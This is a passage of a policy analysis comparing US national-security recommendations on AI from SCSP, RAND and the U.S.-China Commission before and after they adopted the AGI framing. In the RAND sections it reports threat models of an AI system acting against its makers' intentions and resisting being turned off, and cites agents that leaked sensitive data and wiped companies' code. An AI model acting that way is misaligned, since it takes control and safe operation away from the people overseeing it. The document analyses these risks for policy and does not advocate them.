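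The memo keeps three of these in some form. Leadership became the steering committee and the strategy team, research money became the moonshots, and the Special Competitive Studies Project's concern with hardware now extends to power and data centers. Talent is missing, although Schmidt and Work had called the shortage of skilled people "the government's most conspicuous AI deficit". Lack of space is a poor explanation, because their letter was no longer than the memo. The project still warned in a footnote that China might soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United States, but it proposed nothing to prevent this.

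Two explanations seem plausible. The first is political, since the Commission's main remedy for the shortage of AI experts, apart from education, was easier immigration, and SCSP was writing for the transition team of a President who had restricted visas for skilled workers in his first term. The second is that a university for government programmers looks like a slow investment if a machine will soon match people at nearly every cognitive task. SCSP never made this second argument, and eight months earlier it had recommended both immigration reform and AGI preparation in one paper, so politics is the more likely reason.

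Dropping testing is harder to excuse than dropping civil liberties, which might belong in another memo, because testing bears directly on what SCSP wanted to build. SCSP proposed that the government acquire AGI systems for national security and run them from a military base, on a wartime timetable. The Commission had warned that if AI systems "routinely do not work as designed", commanders will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. That warning applies more strongly to a system that can do nearly everything than to one that sorts drone footage.

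The memo mentions cybersecurity standards for AGI developers and, under international cooperation, norms and standards "to mitigate global risks". Otherwise the dangers it describes come from other countries, which may steal American AGI, develop AGI first or turn their own systems against the United States. It has no recommendation about American systems failing or behaving in ways their operators did not intend, although SCSP's earlier *Vision for Competitiveness* had asked the government to invest in reducing that risk.

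## RAND's 2019 review of Pentagon AI and its AGI studies since 2025

RAND published studies of AI and national security in both periods, but they are harder to compare than the work of the AI Commission and SCSP. The Pentagon sponsored the 2019 review to find out whether the department was organized to use AI. RAND's AGI researchers, few of whom worked on that review, have since asked how very capable AI could affect the balance of power and how a President should respond in a crisis. Any difference between the recommendations may come from the different questions rather than from the term AGI.

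### What the Pentagon asked for in 2019

The review originated in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, the same law that created the AI Commission. Section 238(e) required the Pentagon's senior official for AI to study the technology and the department's competitiveness in it. In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND to do the work. JAIC's job was to spread AI throughout the department.

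*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the assignment then became narrower. In January 2019, RAND researchers met the congressional staff who had drafted the section. The staff wanted to know whether the department was ready to build and buy AI. They did not want a comparison with rival powers, although the word "competitiveness" seemed to call for one, and they already had plenty of reports on what the military might do with AI. With those instructions, the team would not have written about an arms race, whatever its members thought of AGI. The JAIC also kept ethics out of the study, because the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, was already writing ethical principles.

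The team held 68 interviews in government, 59 of them in the Pentagon, and 34 at universities and companies, including Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, hospitals and investment banks. It also wrote six historical case studies, mostly on how the Pentagon had adopted earlier technologies such as drones and software, and reviewed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public. The researchers sorted their evidence under six headings: organization, advancement (which includes research and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent. Congressional staff had asked for a method that would also work for other technologies, and the researchers said only the data heading was specific to AI.

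Tarraf and colleagues divided military AI into three overlapping groups. "Enterprise AI" handles office work such as personnel and health records. "Mission-support AI" includes Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone footage. "Operational AI" goes into weapons and has to work against an enemy. As a rule of thumb, they expected spending from 2019 onward to bring enterprise AI into wide use within five years, mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI in more than ten. A short summary by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), repeated this rule and all their recommendations.

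The researchers based their cautious forecast on the deep learning of the time, which failed easily in unfamiliar conditions and needed large amounts of labeled data. They did not assume these limits would last. Breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict, they wrote, so the Pentagon should keep paying for basic research that might lead to one.

### The eleven recommendations

RAND published the review on December 17, 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019). The researchers found the department "significantly challenged" under all six of their headings and made eleven recommendations.

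Five of these recommendations were about organization. The Pentagon had told the JAIC to spread AI across the armed forces but had given it little power over the services, which controlled their own money and people. Tarraf and colleagues suggested that Congress could help give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, or that the department could set up a council of service representatives under the JAIC's director and strengthen a central AI office in each service. They also wanted five-year plans with measurable goals, regular reviews of all the department's AI investments, and a workshop where its AI teams would show each other their work.

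RAND's researchers found in 2019 that existing testing methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where lives depend on the system. Mathematical proofs of safety did not scale to large systems, and simulations left out parts of the real world. For machine learning, the training data also had to be checked. The researchers recommended that the JAIC lead a joint effort with industry and universities, and that every funded AI project set aside money for testing.

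Some of RAND's industry interviewees preferred to watch an AI system while it runs and step in when it fails. RAND responded that this works only if operators notice the failure early enough, can live with its consequences and can take the system offline. It warned that none of these conditions may hold on a battlefield.

The Pentagon's data were often missing or unusable. An Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether it counts only the working ones. Tarraf and colleagues urged the department to collect more data and share more of it internally. They also recommended releasing some data sets, which did not have to concern critical missions, to attract outside researchers to military problems.

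RAND's 2019 review recommended "permeability" for talent, which meant making it easy for people to move between civilian, reserve and active-duty posts and jobs outside government. AI specialists expected to change roles or employers every two to four years, while Pentagon careers were much longer. The review also recommended more openness, since it is hard to recruit people to a mission they cannot talk about.

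The 2019 review's last recommendation was to bring AI researchers, developers and military operators together. One option was for each service to have an experimental unit that would test new technology, starting with ideas on a whiteboard, so that operators could influence the design and work out how to use it. The recommendation appears again in RAND's advice on AGI.

### The five problems of 2025

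In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on AGI and national security. Predd had helped lead the RAND center that hosted the 2019 review, but neither he nor Mitre was among its authors. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, they define AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and they doubt that anyone will be able to tell exactly when a company has reached it.

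Mitre presented the paper's argument to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 25, 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. He then set out five problems that AGI might cause:

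- Wonder weapons: a country might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back.
- Systemic shifts in power: widespread military use of AGI might change whether it pays to hide or to search, to have a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and to command from the center or delegate.
- Empowered nonexperts: an AI system might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to amateurs, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.
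- Artificial entities: an AI system might act on its own in the world, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability: countries racing to build AGI might start a war because they misjudge each other's progress.

Mitre told an audience a few months later that easing one of these problems could worsen another, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), the consultancy NSI's summary of the talk. For instance, a crash program to get a wonder weapon first would probably add to the instability.

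Some of the five problems depend less on AGI than others. On systemic shifts, Mitre cited historical research suggesting that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. The Pentagon had created the JAIC to get AI adopted, and the 2019 review was almost entirely about that effort. The AI Commission's warnings about AI-enabled biotechnology likewise preceded the concern about amateurs gaining weapons expertise. The problem of artificial entities is the hardest to find in the earlier reports. The 2019 researchers worried that AI systems would fail, while Mitre worried that one might pursue the wrong objective very effectively.

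### What Mitre advised

The written testimony lists five problems but makes almost no recommendations. Mitre suggested only that the problems could serve as a checklist for judging the next National Defense Strategy. He was more specific in a video that RAND published with the testimony, giving the government three pieces of advice.

He wanted national security officials to understand the current state of the technology because private companies, not the government, are developing it. The 2019 team also wanted officials to have a better view of AI, through investment reviews and workshops, but it meant the Pentagon's own AI. The advice now concerns private companies' AI, and the obvious cause is the rise of companies such as OpenAI. Officials would have the same reason to follow these companies' work even if they had never heard of AGI.

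Mitre also wanted the government to look for military uses of AI by putting it "in the hands of the operators" and letting them experiment, with enough computing power and the right networks. This recommendation carries over from 2019, when RAND's researchers proposed experimental units in almost the same form and called computing and networks necessary investments. Mitre's reason was more dramatic, since he hoped the experiments might reveal paths to a wonder weapon, but an Army unit would do much the same things under either recommendation.

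His last recommendation was to prepare plans for contingencies, such as losing control of an AI system or a technological surprise that puts China ahead. Neither has a counterpart in the 2019 review. The plan for a Chinese surprise is weak evidence that the AGI framing changed the recommendations, because the 2019 team had instructions not to compare the United States with its rivals, and military planners prepare for surprises in every field. The plan for loss of control is stronger evidence, because it makes sense only if an AI system might resist being turned off. The 2019 review considered that circumstances might prevent people from taking a system offline, but not that the system itself might prevent it.

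Two months earlier, SCSP had asked for its own set of emergency options, the AGI attack framework. Mitre's request was broader because it covered accidents as well as enemies. It was also vaguer, since he did not say what the plans should contain.

### What officials chose in the exercises

RAND has tried to find out what such plans might contain by simulating the crises. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. RAND gives them an emergency involving advanced AI, someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants recommend a response.

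*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. The scenario begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI.

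The participants first had difficulty judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had what it claimed. They wanted the government to have enough expertise to make such judgments quickly. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies before a crisis. Both wishes resemble Mitre's advice to understand the technology.

To help the company, participants mostly proposed familiar measures, often capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw a chance to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The AI Commission had asked for large public investments in AI research and chip factories, and in 2019 Tarraf and colleagues had wanted to share some Pentagon data with outsiders. Their proposal was much more modest, however. It was meant to interest researchers in the military's problems, while the exercise participants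 would have shared secrets to speed up a company's progress toward AGI.

Their disagreement about China followed their beliefs about AGI. Those most concerned about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's, while those more worried about threats to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an entente with Beijing. Believing that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage made people more willing to accept measures that could destabilize relations with China. Predd and colleagues note that the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

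All the participants faced an AGI scenario, yet they recommended different things. Their advice depended more on what they expected AGI to do, and how soon, than on the AGI label itself.

The exercises are less useful for estimating what a real administration would do. The participants' staffs presented them with courses of action, which may have introduced the familiar tools, and a scenario in which a company asks for help naturally leads to discussion of how to help it. No comparison group faced the same crisis without the word AGI. The participants' choices are also not RAND's recommendations. According to Girven, RAND planned to combine the lessons of several scenarios into practical advice later.

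The other scenarios involve different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

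### Resilience in 2026

In 2026, several RAND researchers turned to resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than trying to win an all-out race or slow progress. The country would do this by making the American AI industry and its infrastructure harder to disrupt and by developing defenses against enemies' fast-changing AI weapons.

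Their model is the Cold War, when changes in strategy made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. The name recalls nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, which gave the other side less reason to attack. By analogy, a country that can survive a rival's AI breakthrough has less reason to panic about it.

SCSP had also worried about a rival's breakthrough, but it proposed the moonshots and the attack framework in response. In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr criticizes a related doctrine, under which the great powers would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack each other's AI projects. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's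 progress to justify starting a war. So although SCSP and RAND both expected AGI to transform security, they disagreed about whether to prepare attacks or defenses.

Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) moves further from the idea of an AI race. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many parts that affect each other quickly, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents, which act on their own and at high speed, to make such accidents more common. His examples include agents that leaked sensitive information and agents that wiped companies' code.

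He sets aside both utopia and human extinction and describes four futures in between. The benefits of AI are large in all four, but the harm rises from occasional small incidents to a "firestorm" of damage that spreads between companies and countries. He argues that what matters in the long run is the net benefit a country accumulates, so a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still come out ahead if it handles accidents better.

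Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. To use invented numbers that are not Jackson's, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 95, for a net gain of 5. The runner-up starts five years later, but its costs are only 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year and overtakes the winner a little more than ten years after the winner began. If the winner's costs were 50 instead, a runner-up with 5% lower costs would need over a century to catch up. The argument is therefore strong only if the costs of AI come close to its benefits or exceed them, and Jackson agrees that resilience is less critical in the milder futures.

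His advice covers every level of society:

- Individuals should limit what AI agents can reach, for example by keeping some money in an account that the agent cannot use.
- Companies should cap how fast their agents can act and be able to stop them.
- Operators of power grids and other infrastructure should be able to run them without AI, and data centers should be able to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without closing the whole site.
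- State and local emergency managers should rehearse AI accidents and find out beforehand whether they have the authority to disconnect a system.
- The national government should set rules for liability and insurance, help displaced workers and update its protection of critical infrastructure.

Several of these measures would help meet the conditions that Tarraf and colleagues set in 2019 for relying on monitoring, namely that people can spot a failure early, survive it and turn the system off. Jackson applies a concern about military systems to the whole country. He gives less attention to testing before use because he assumes that some accidents will happen anyway.

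Jackson's recommendations depend little on the concept of AGI. He uses "advanced AI" for existing systems as well as for AGI and superintelligence, and the accidents he cites have already happened. He acknowledges that his ideas come from Cold War civil defense and the policies that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he adapts the "See Something, Say Something" campaign into a way for the public to report misbehaving AI. His framing does change the argument for resilience, which he presents as a way to beat rivals as well as a safety measure. That may be an astute way to persuade an administration that talks about winning to adopt an old idea.

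### New questions and familiar actions

The table compares RAND's later advice and the choices made in the Two Moonshots exercise with the 2019 review, or with the AI Commission's report where the review has no match.

| Source | Advice or choice | Closest earlier match | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre | Understand the current technology | RAND 2019: reviews of the Pentagon's own AI | Redirected |
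| Mitre | Let operators experiment | RAND 2019: experimental units | Carried over |
| Mitre | Plan for loss of control | None | New |
| Mitre | Plan for a Chinese surprise | None | New |
| Predd and colleagues (participants) | Capital for AI companies | AI Commission: money for research and chip factories | Redirected |
| Predd and colleagues (participants) | Looser energy rules | None | New |
| Predd and colleagues (participants) | Sensitive data for AI companies | RAND 2019: release of selected data sets | Redirected, with higher stakes |
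| Predd and colleagues (participants) | Entente with China | AI Commission: dialogues with China | Enlarged |
| Frelinger and Mueller | A resilient AI industry and defenses against enemy AI | AI Commission: defenses against AI-enabled attacks | Redirected |
| Jackson | Prepare society for AI accidents | None in the AI reports | New |

Four of the ten items are new, but only the plan for loss of control clearly depends on a premise about AGI. Energy rules became a concern because data centers use so much electricity. Jackson's program is new to defense AI reports but decades old in homeland security. The codes count advice borrowed from another field as new, which is a weakness.

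RAND's questions changed far more than its recommendations. In 2019, it examined whether the Pentagon could put AI to use. Since 2025, its researchers have examined whether AGI could upset the balance of power, start a war or escape human control. Yet they still often advise officials to learn about the technology, experiment with it and strengthen defenses, as people had before. RAND has also done technical work on protecting model weights, a subject the 2019 review did not discuss.

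Much of the 2019 advice has no counterpart in these AGI papers. They do not propose a new structure for the Pentagon's AI offices or new career paths for its specialists, and they include little on cleaning up its data. These omissions do not show that RAND lost interest in the problems. RAND studied them for the 2019 review under a particular contract, and a Senate witness with five minutes to speak about AGI would be unlikely to discuss military databases.

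### Different sponsors and different teams

The two bodies of work came from different parts of RAND. The National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded center that works for the Pentagon, carried out the 2019 review with a large team that included specialists in machine learning, military purchasing and personnel. Mitre heads a newer division for global and emerging risks. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative commissioned the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page lists decision-makers in private companies as well as in government among the intended readers.

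Each arrangement could have influenced the advice. The JAIC sponsored the 2019 review, which recommended more authority for the JAIC. The review cited evidence from companies that had centralized their AI work, and it also offered an alternative, but the JAIC probably welcomed the recommendation. A center dedicated to AGI also has reason to treat AGI as important. Mitre's testimony carried the usual notice that the opinions were his own, so it should not be taken as RAND's position.

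Besides Predd, Edward Geist links the two periods. He worked on the 2019 review and co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Two people are too few to show how RAND's staff changed their minds, and the comparison is much weaker than the one between the AI Commission and SCSP.

A better comparison is within 2026, when Geist, Frelinger and Mueller also contributed to a study of AI and warfare whose published summary does not mention AGI. In it, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against decentralized command, and cyber offense against defense. Three of these contests are nearly the same as ones Mitre had listed under systemic shifts from AGI, so RAND's researchers could ask at least some of the new strategic questions without the AGI label. Their preliminary answer,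 that the armed forces may have to change how they operate to get the most out of AI, could have appeared in the 2019 review.

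## The U.S.-China Commission before and after its call for an AGI Manhattan Project

RAND's 2019 review and its AGI papers are hard to compare because they covered different questions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is easier to compare over time because it gives the same readers the same kind of advice every year. Congress created it in October 2000, during the debate over permanent normal trade with China, to report on what that trade meant for national security. According to Commissioner Michael Kuiken in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, the commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publish a report with recommendations.

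The recommendations come from the report's chapters, whose subjects change from year to year. If AI is missing from one year's recommendations, the commissioners may simply have spent that year on something else.

### AI in the lists from 2016 to 2023

The commissioners named AI in their recommendations as early as 2016. That year, according to USCC's *Recommendations*, a web page that lists them by year, they called for congressional hearings on how to strengthen American industries such as AI, self-driving vehicles and semiconductors against China's industrial plans. In 2017 they asked for a national plan for advanced science and technology, updated every two years.

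The 2019 report had a chapter section on AI, new materials and new energy. It led to five recommendations:

- The Justice Department should bring back an FBI advisory board on higher education, where university representatives and federal agencies would meet twice a year to discuss academic espionage and the protection of sensitive research.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, should assess Beijing's efforts to use foreign students and researchers to obtain American research, and whether visa screening could identify the people involved.
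- Congress should extend the research tax credit to the first stages of putting new products, processes and software to use, provided that they increase the production of goods made mainly in the United States.
- The US Geological Survey should monitor the materials that critical manufacturers need and warn of shortages or growing foreign control.
- The National Science Foundation should study whether Chinese organizations were shaping international standards for emerging technologies to suit their government.

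Only the title of the section mentions AI. All five recommendations could apply equally well to other technologies, such as batteries, probably by design, since the section covered several. The commissioners treated AI as something American companies and universities were developing and China might take, and did not suggest that the government build any.

None of the recommendations from 2020 to 2023 mentions AI, although a few cover related technologies. In 2021 the commissioners recommended limits on Chinese developers of self-driving vehicles and a report on Chinese cloud computing companies. In 2023 they asked for a yearly evaluation of whether the new chip export controls were working. The 2023 list appeared about a year after ChatGPT, so the arrival of capable language models was not enough by itself to make the commissioners mention AI in their recommendations again.

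### The first recommendation of 2024

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first was the "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The Commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards: a system must at least match people in every cognitive domain, and it must also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary person at everything would meet the first standard and fail the second. The difference would matter to anyone who had to write a contract for the program and decide when the contractor had finished. The web page has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass", which is why some newspapers quoted "usurp".

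Specifically, the commission recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

Congress generally approves money one year at a time, and officials may not promise money it has not approved. A company that builds an expensive factory or data center for the government therefore risks losing its customer after a year. Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency commit for longer, often with a payment to the company if the government cancels. The Pentagon has bought submarines and aircraft this way for decades.

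A DX rating gives an order first priority for scarce equipment. It is one of two ratings, along with DO, in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department runs under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company must schedule DO orders ahead of ordinary commercial orders when it could not otherwise deliver them on time, and DX orders ahead of both. It must generally accept a rated order, and it passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the priority also covers parts and materials. The Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs, and in 2007 gave it to the mine-resistant trucks American troops needed in Iraq.

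Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers a month. Power companies have ordered six, and the Army has ordered four under a DO rating. Then a data center in the AGI program places a DX order for five. The factory now makes five for the data center, four for the Army, and one for the power companies, which must wait for the other five.

A DX rating gives an order priority but provides no money or extra transformers. It would speed up AGI only if AI companies were short of equipment that other buyers were getting, and those buyers would then have to wait. The rating would also help much less if the Pentagon applied it very widely, because all DX orders have equal priority. If every chip, server and transformer for AI had the rating, AI companies would mostly be competing with each other. The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is broad enough to allow this.

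The commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project included no budget, deadline, site or director, and it did not specify whether the government would own the AGI it paid for. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project and the government owned the plants, whereas the 2024 proposal is closer to a very large purchase from private companies. It also contains nothing about testing AGI, guarding it from theft or keeping it under human control.

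### The argument over the evidence

The report gives very little argument for a recommendation this large. On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He noted that AGI came up only a handful of times in 793 pages, always in the parts that set out recommendations. The chapters that should have supported the proposal did not discuss AGI. Other readers found technical slips, including a reference to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

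The report's introduction supports Lovely's account. It describes China's subsidies, its purges of officials, its support for Russia and its pressure on the Philippines. It mentions AI once, in a list of industries that Beijing subsidizes, and never mentions AGI, even though the commission's first recommendation is a crash program for AGI. Looking ahead to 2025, the commissioners call for a coalition of like-minded countries that would align their trade and investment policies.

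The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's claim that the United States and China are "neck and neck". That claim covers critical and emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying by technology. Being close in AI would not show that either government had decided to build AGI.

Commissioners made the missing argument in interviews and at a hearing. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Martina and Tong (2024), who reported his remarks, noted that the commissioners had stressed partnerships with companies but had offered no specific investment strategies. The Washington Times reported that Kuiken thought the United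 States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

Helberg's historical point is weaker support than it looks because it concerns the countries that first exploit a technology, which may not be the ones that invented it. A few months later, RAND's Jim Mitre used similar history to argue that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. If he is right, the Pentagon might gain more from following the 2019 advice to spread existing AI through the armed forces than from paying for AGI.

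Axios (2025) interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then USCC's vice chair, in February. Asked what the project would involve, Kuiken replied that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch." He also cited the space race and the Apollo program.

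His answer clarifies the proposal but offers little evidence for it. The claim that everyone is heading toward AGI fairly described the leading American AI companies, which were already spending heavily without a government program, but it is not evidence that the Chinese government was racing them. Leaving the details to the executive branch is more defensible, because a body that advises Congress does not run programs and would probably design one badly.

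Kuiken thought the Chinese were doing better than Americans believed. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said at an event in Washington in May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). He had a recent example in DeepSeek, whose model had surprised many Americans that January and shown that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American models. But outsiders cannot check his assumption that China's best work is hidden.

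The commissioners may have known more than they could publish. They received classified briefings in 2024 and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. This could explain why all 12 approved a proposal with so little published evidence behind it. But the proposal was public, and the classified material gave Congress and the public little reason to share the commissioners' confidence.

Other critics asked what would happen after a victory. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern challenged supporters of a race to state their "long-term exit plan", and asked what good it would do the United States to get AGI a year or two before China if it then stood by while China caught up. Gwern also thought an American victory highly plausible, because "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing".

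The 2024 recommendation does not answer this. In calling the disadvantage "perpetual," Kuiken assumes that the leader stays ahead, perhaps because AGI would speed up its own improvement or because the leader would use it to hold the other side back. The report never argues that AGI would speed up its own improvement, which is a prediction about technology. Holding the other side back would be a policy, and probably a dangerous one, which the commissioners would have had to propose openly. SCSP partly did so two months later with its attack framework.

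### Chips, quantum computers and a classified annex in 2025

Neither the program nor the term AGI appears in any of the 28 items on the next year's list, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). AI still appears, mostly in items about chips, robots and the power grid.

The tenth item would change how American companies supply advanced chips to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would require technology that tracks export-controlled chips, to catch people who divert them to China and other countries of concern. It would also move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which chips above a certain level of performance, if not already barred from export, would be available abroad only through the cloud. Companies renting out this computing power would have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Renting lets a company cut off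 a customer's access, whereas an exported chip is very hard to get back.

The commissioners used their most urgent language for quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. They wanted Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, focused on cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. To reach it, they proposed significant funding, better laboratories, training programs and a new institute for quantum software. News coverage also emphasized quantum, as in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

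The case for Quantum First closely resembles the case Kuiken made for AGI. The commissioners wrote that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences." They presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. This time they put the argument in the recommendation itself and openly called it a presumption. The danger was also more concrete, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. AI appears in the argument only in parentheses, in a sentence about the advantages of leading in "quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

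Item 14 describes robots and drones as "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence". It recommends a task force under the National Security Advisor and work by several departments. The Pentagon would quickly build and deploy autonomous systems for jobs from maintenance to combat, the Commerce Department would investigate whether Chinese companies were selling robots at unfairly low prices, and the Labor Department would retrain workers whose jobs had been automated. These are fairly practical AI measures, and none of them depends on AGI.

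AGI is no longer on the public list of recommendations, but the commissioners may not have dropped it. The eighth item is a single sentence referring Congress to a classified annex for a recommendation on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The annex might contain a more detailed version of the AGI program, or it might be about something else entirely, such as chipmaking or sabotage.

The commissioners repeat past recommendations when they think Congress should have followed them. In their 2025 list, they again asked for tighter screening of foreign investment and reminded Congress that they had made recommendations about it in 2017 and 2023. They included no such reminder about the AGI program, although it had been their first recommendation in 2024. This may be partly because the 2024 report had a chapter on competition in emerging technologies, while the closest equivalent in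 2025 was about manufacturing and innovation.

### Open models and data in 2026

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper from March, still includes the 2024 definition of AGI in a short guide to AI concepts, but it focuses on a different danger. It argues that China gives away open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that using AI throughout its factories produces industrial data that competitors lack. Open models also reduce the computing power that factories need. American chip controls might therefore limit the training of Chinese models without preventing China from gaining an advantage.

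The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project was based on the danger that China might build AGI first. *Two Loops* offers a competing theory, in which China could gain by applying ordinary AI more widely, whether or not it ever builds AGI. An American crash program to build AGI would do little to counter that.

Kuiken had moved in the same direction by August. He called a national data strategy the commissioners' most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site 观察者网. A USCC report published that week argued that leading American AI companies had largely used up the open internet's training material, while China was collecting business and factory data that nobody can copy from websites.

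USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* appeared on November 18, 2026. It has chapters on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and on the layers of technology that AI depends on, "from wafer to weights". These gave the commissioners an obvious place for an AGI recommendation, so a change of chapters, which might explain AGI's absence in 2025, is a poor explanation for its absence in 2026.

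Of the 30 recommendations, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes several on AI and data:

- Anyone using Chinese open models for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and an authorization that expires. Suppliers would have to disclose more about where their models come from.
- Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. The rule would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them.
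- A "U.S. Data Initiative" would coordinate the government's management of its data and have people actively agree to the use of their personal information.
- Data brokers would need consumers' consent to sell or share personal information, and could not transfer sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary even with consent.

Radio Free Asia's news story about the 30 recommendations does not mention an AGI program. The story had to leave some recommendations out, but it probably would have mentioned a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

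The certification rule for chips and the DX rating both respond to a shortage of AI hardware by putting American buyers first. The DX rating would give priority to an AGI program's orders, while the certification rule would exclude some Chinese customers. The commissioners could pursue much the same aim in 2026 without an AGI program to justify it.

A change of leadership does not explain why AGI disappeared from the public lists. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the program to Axios, were chair and vice chair by November 2026. After the report came out, they warned that China could use American chips and AI to strengthen its military, according to USCC. The program's best-known advocate, who now had more influence, was campaigning for a data strategy.

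### Old tools and a new goal

The table pairs USCC's main AI and technology recommendations since 2024 with the closest item in its earlier lists. Some of those earlier items date from 2022 or later, so the codes measure what was new for USCC, which is not always what was new compared with the reports of 2018 to 2021.

| Year | Recommendation | Closest earlier item | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Government program to acquire AGI | 2016: hearings on strengthening AI and other industries | New |
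| 2024 | Multiyear contracts with AI companies | 2021: multiyear military aid for Taiwan | Redirected |
| 2024 | DX rating for AI equipment | 2022: Defense Production Act powers for drug ingredients | Redirected |
| 2025 | Tracking technology for exported chips | 2021: more checks on the users of exported technology | Enlarged |
| 2025 | Cloud rental in place of chip sales | None | New |
| 2025 | "Quantum First" by 2030 | 2024: quantum investment and a supply chain roadmap | Enlarged |
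| 2025 | Task force on robots and drones | 2024: import limits on Chinese humanoid robots | Enlarged |
| 2025 | Classified technology item | Unknown | Not coded |
| 2026 | Security reviews of Chinese open models | 2021: report on Chinese cloud companies | Redirected |
| 2026 | Certification by chip exporters | 2025: stricter licensing of chip exports | Redirected |
| 2026 | U.S. Data Initiative | 2020: consent rules for ancestry and health tests | Enlarged, with new parts |

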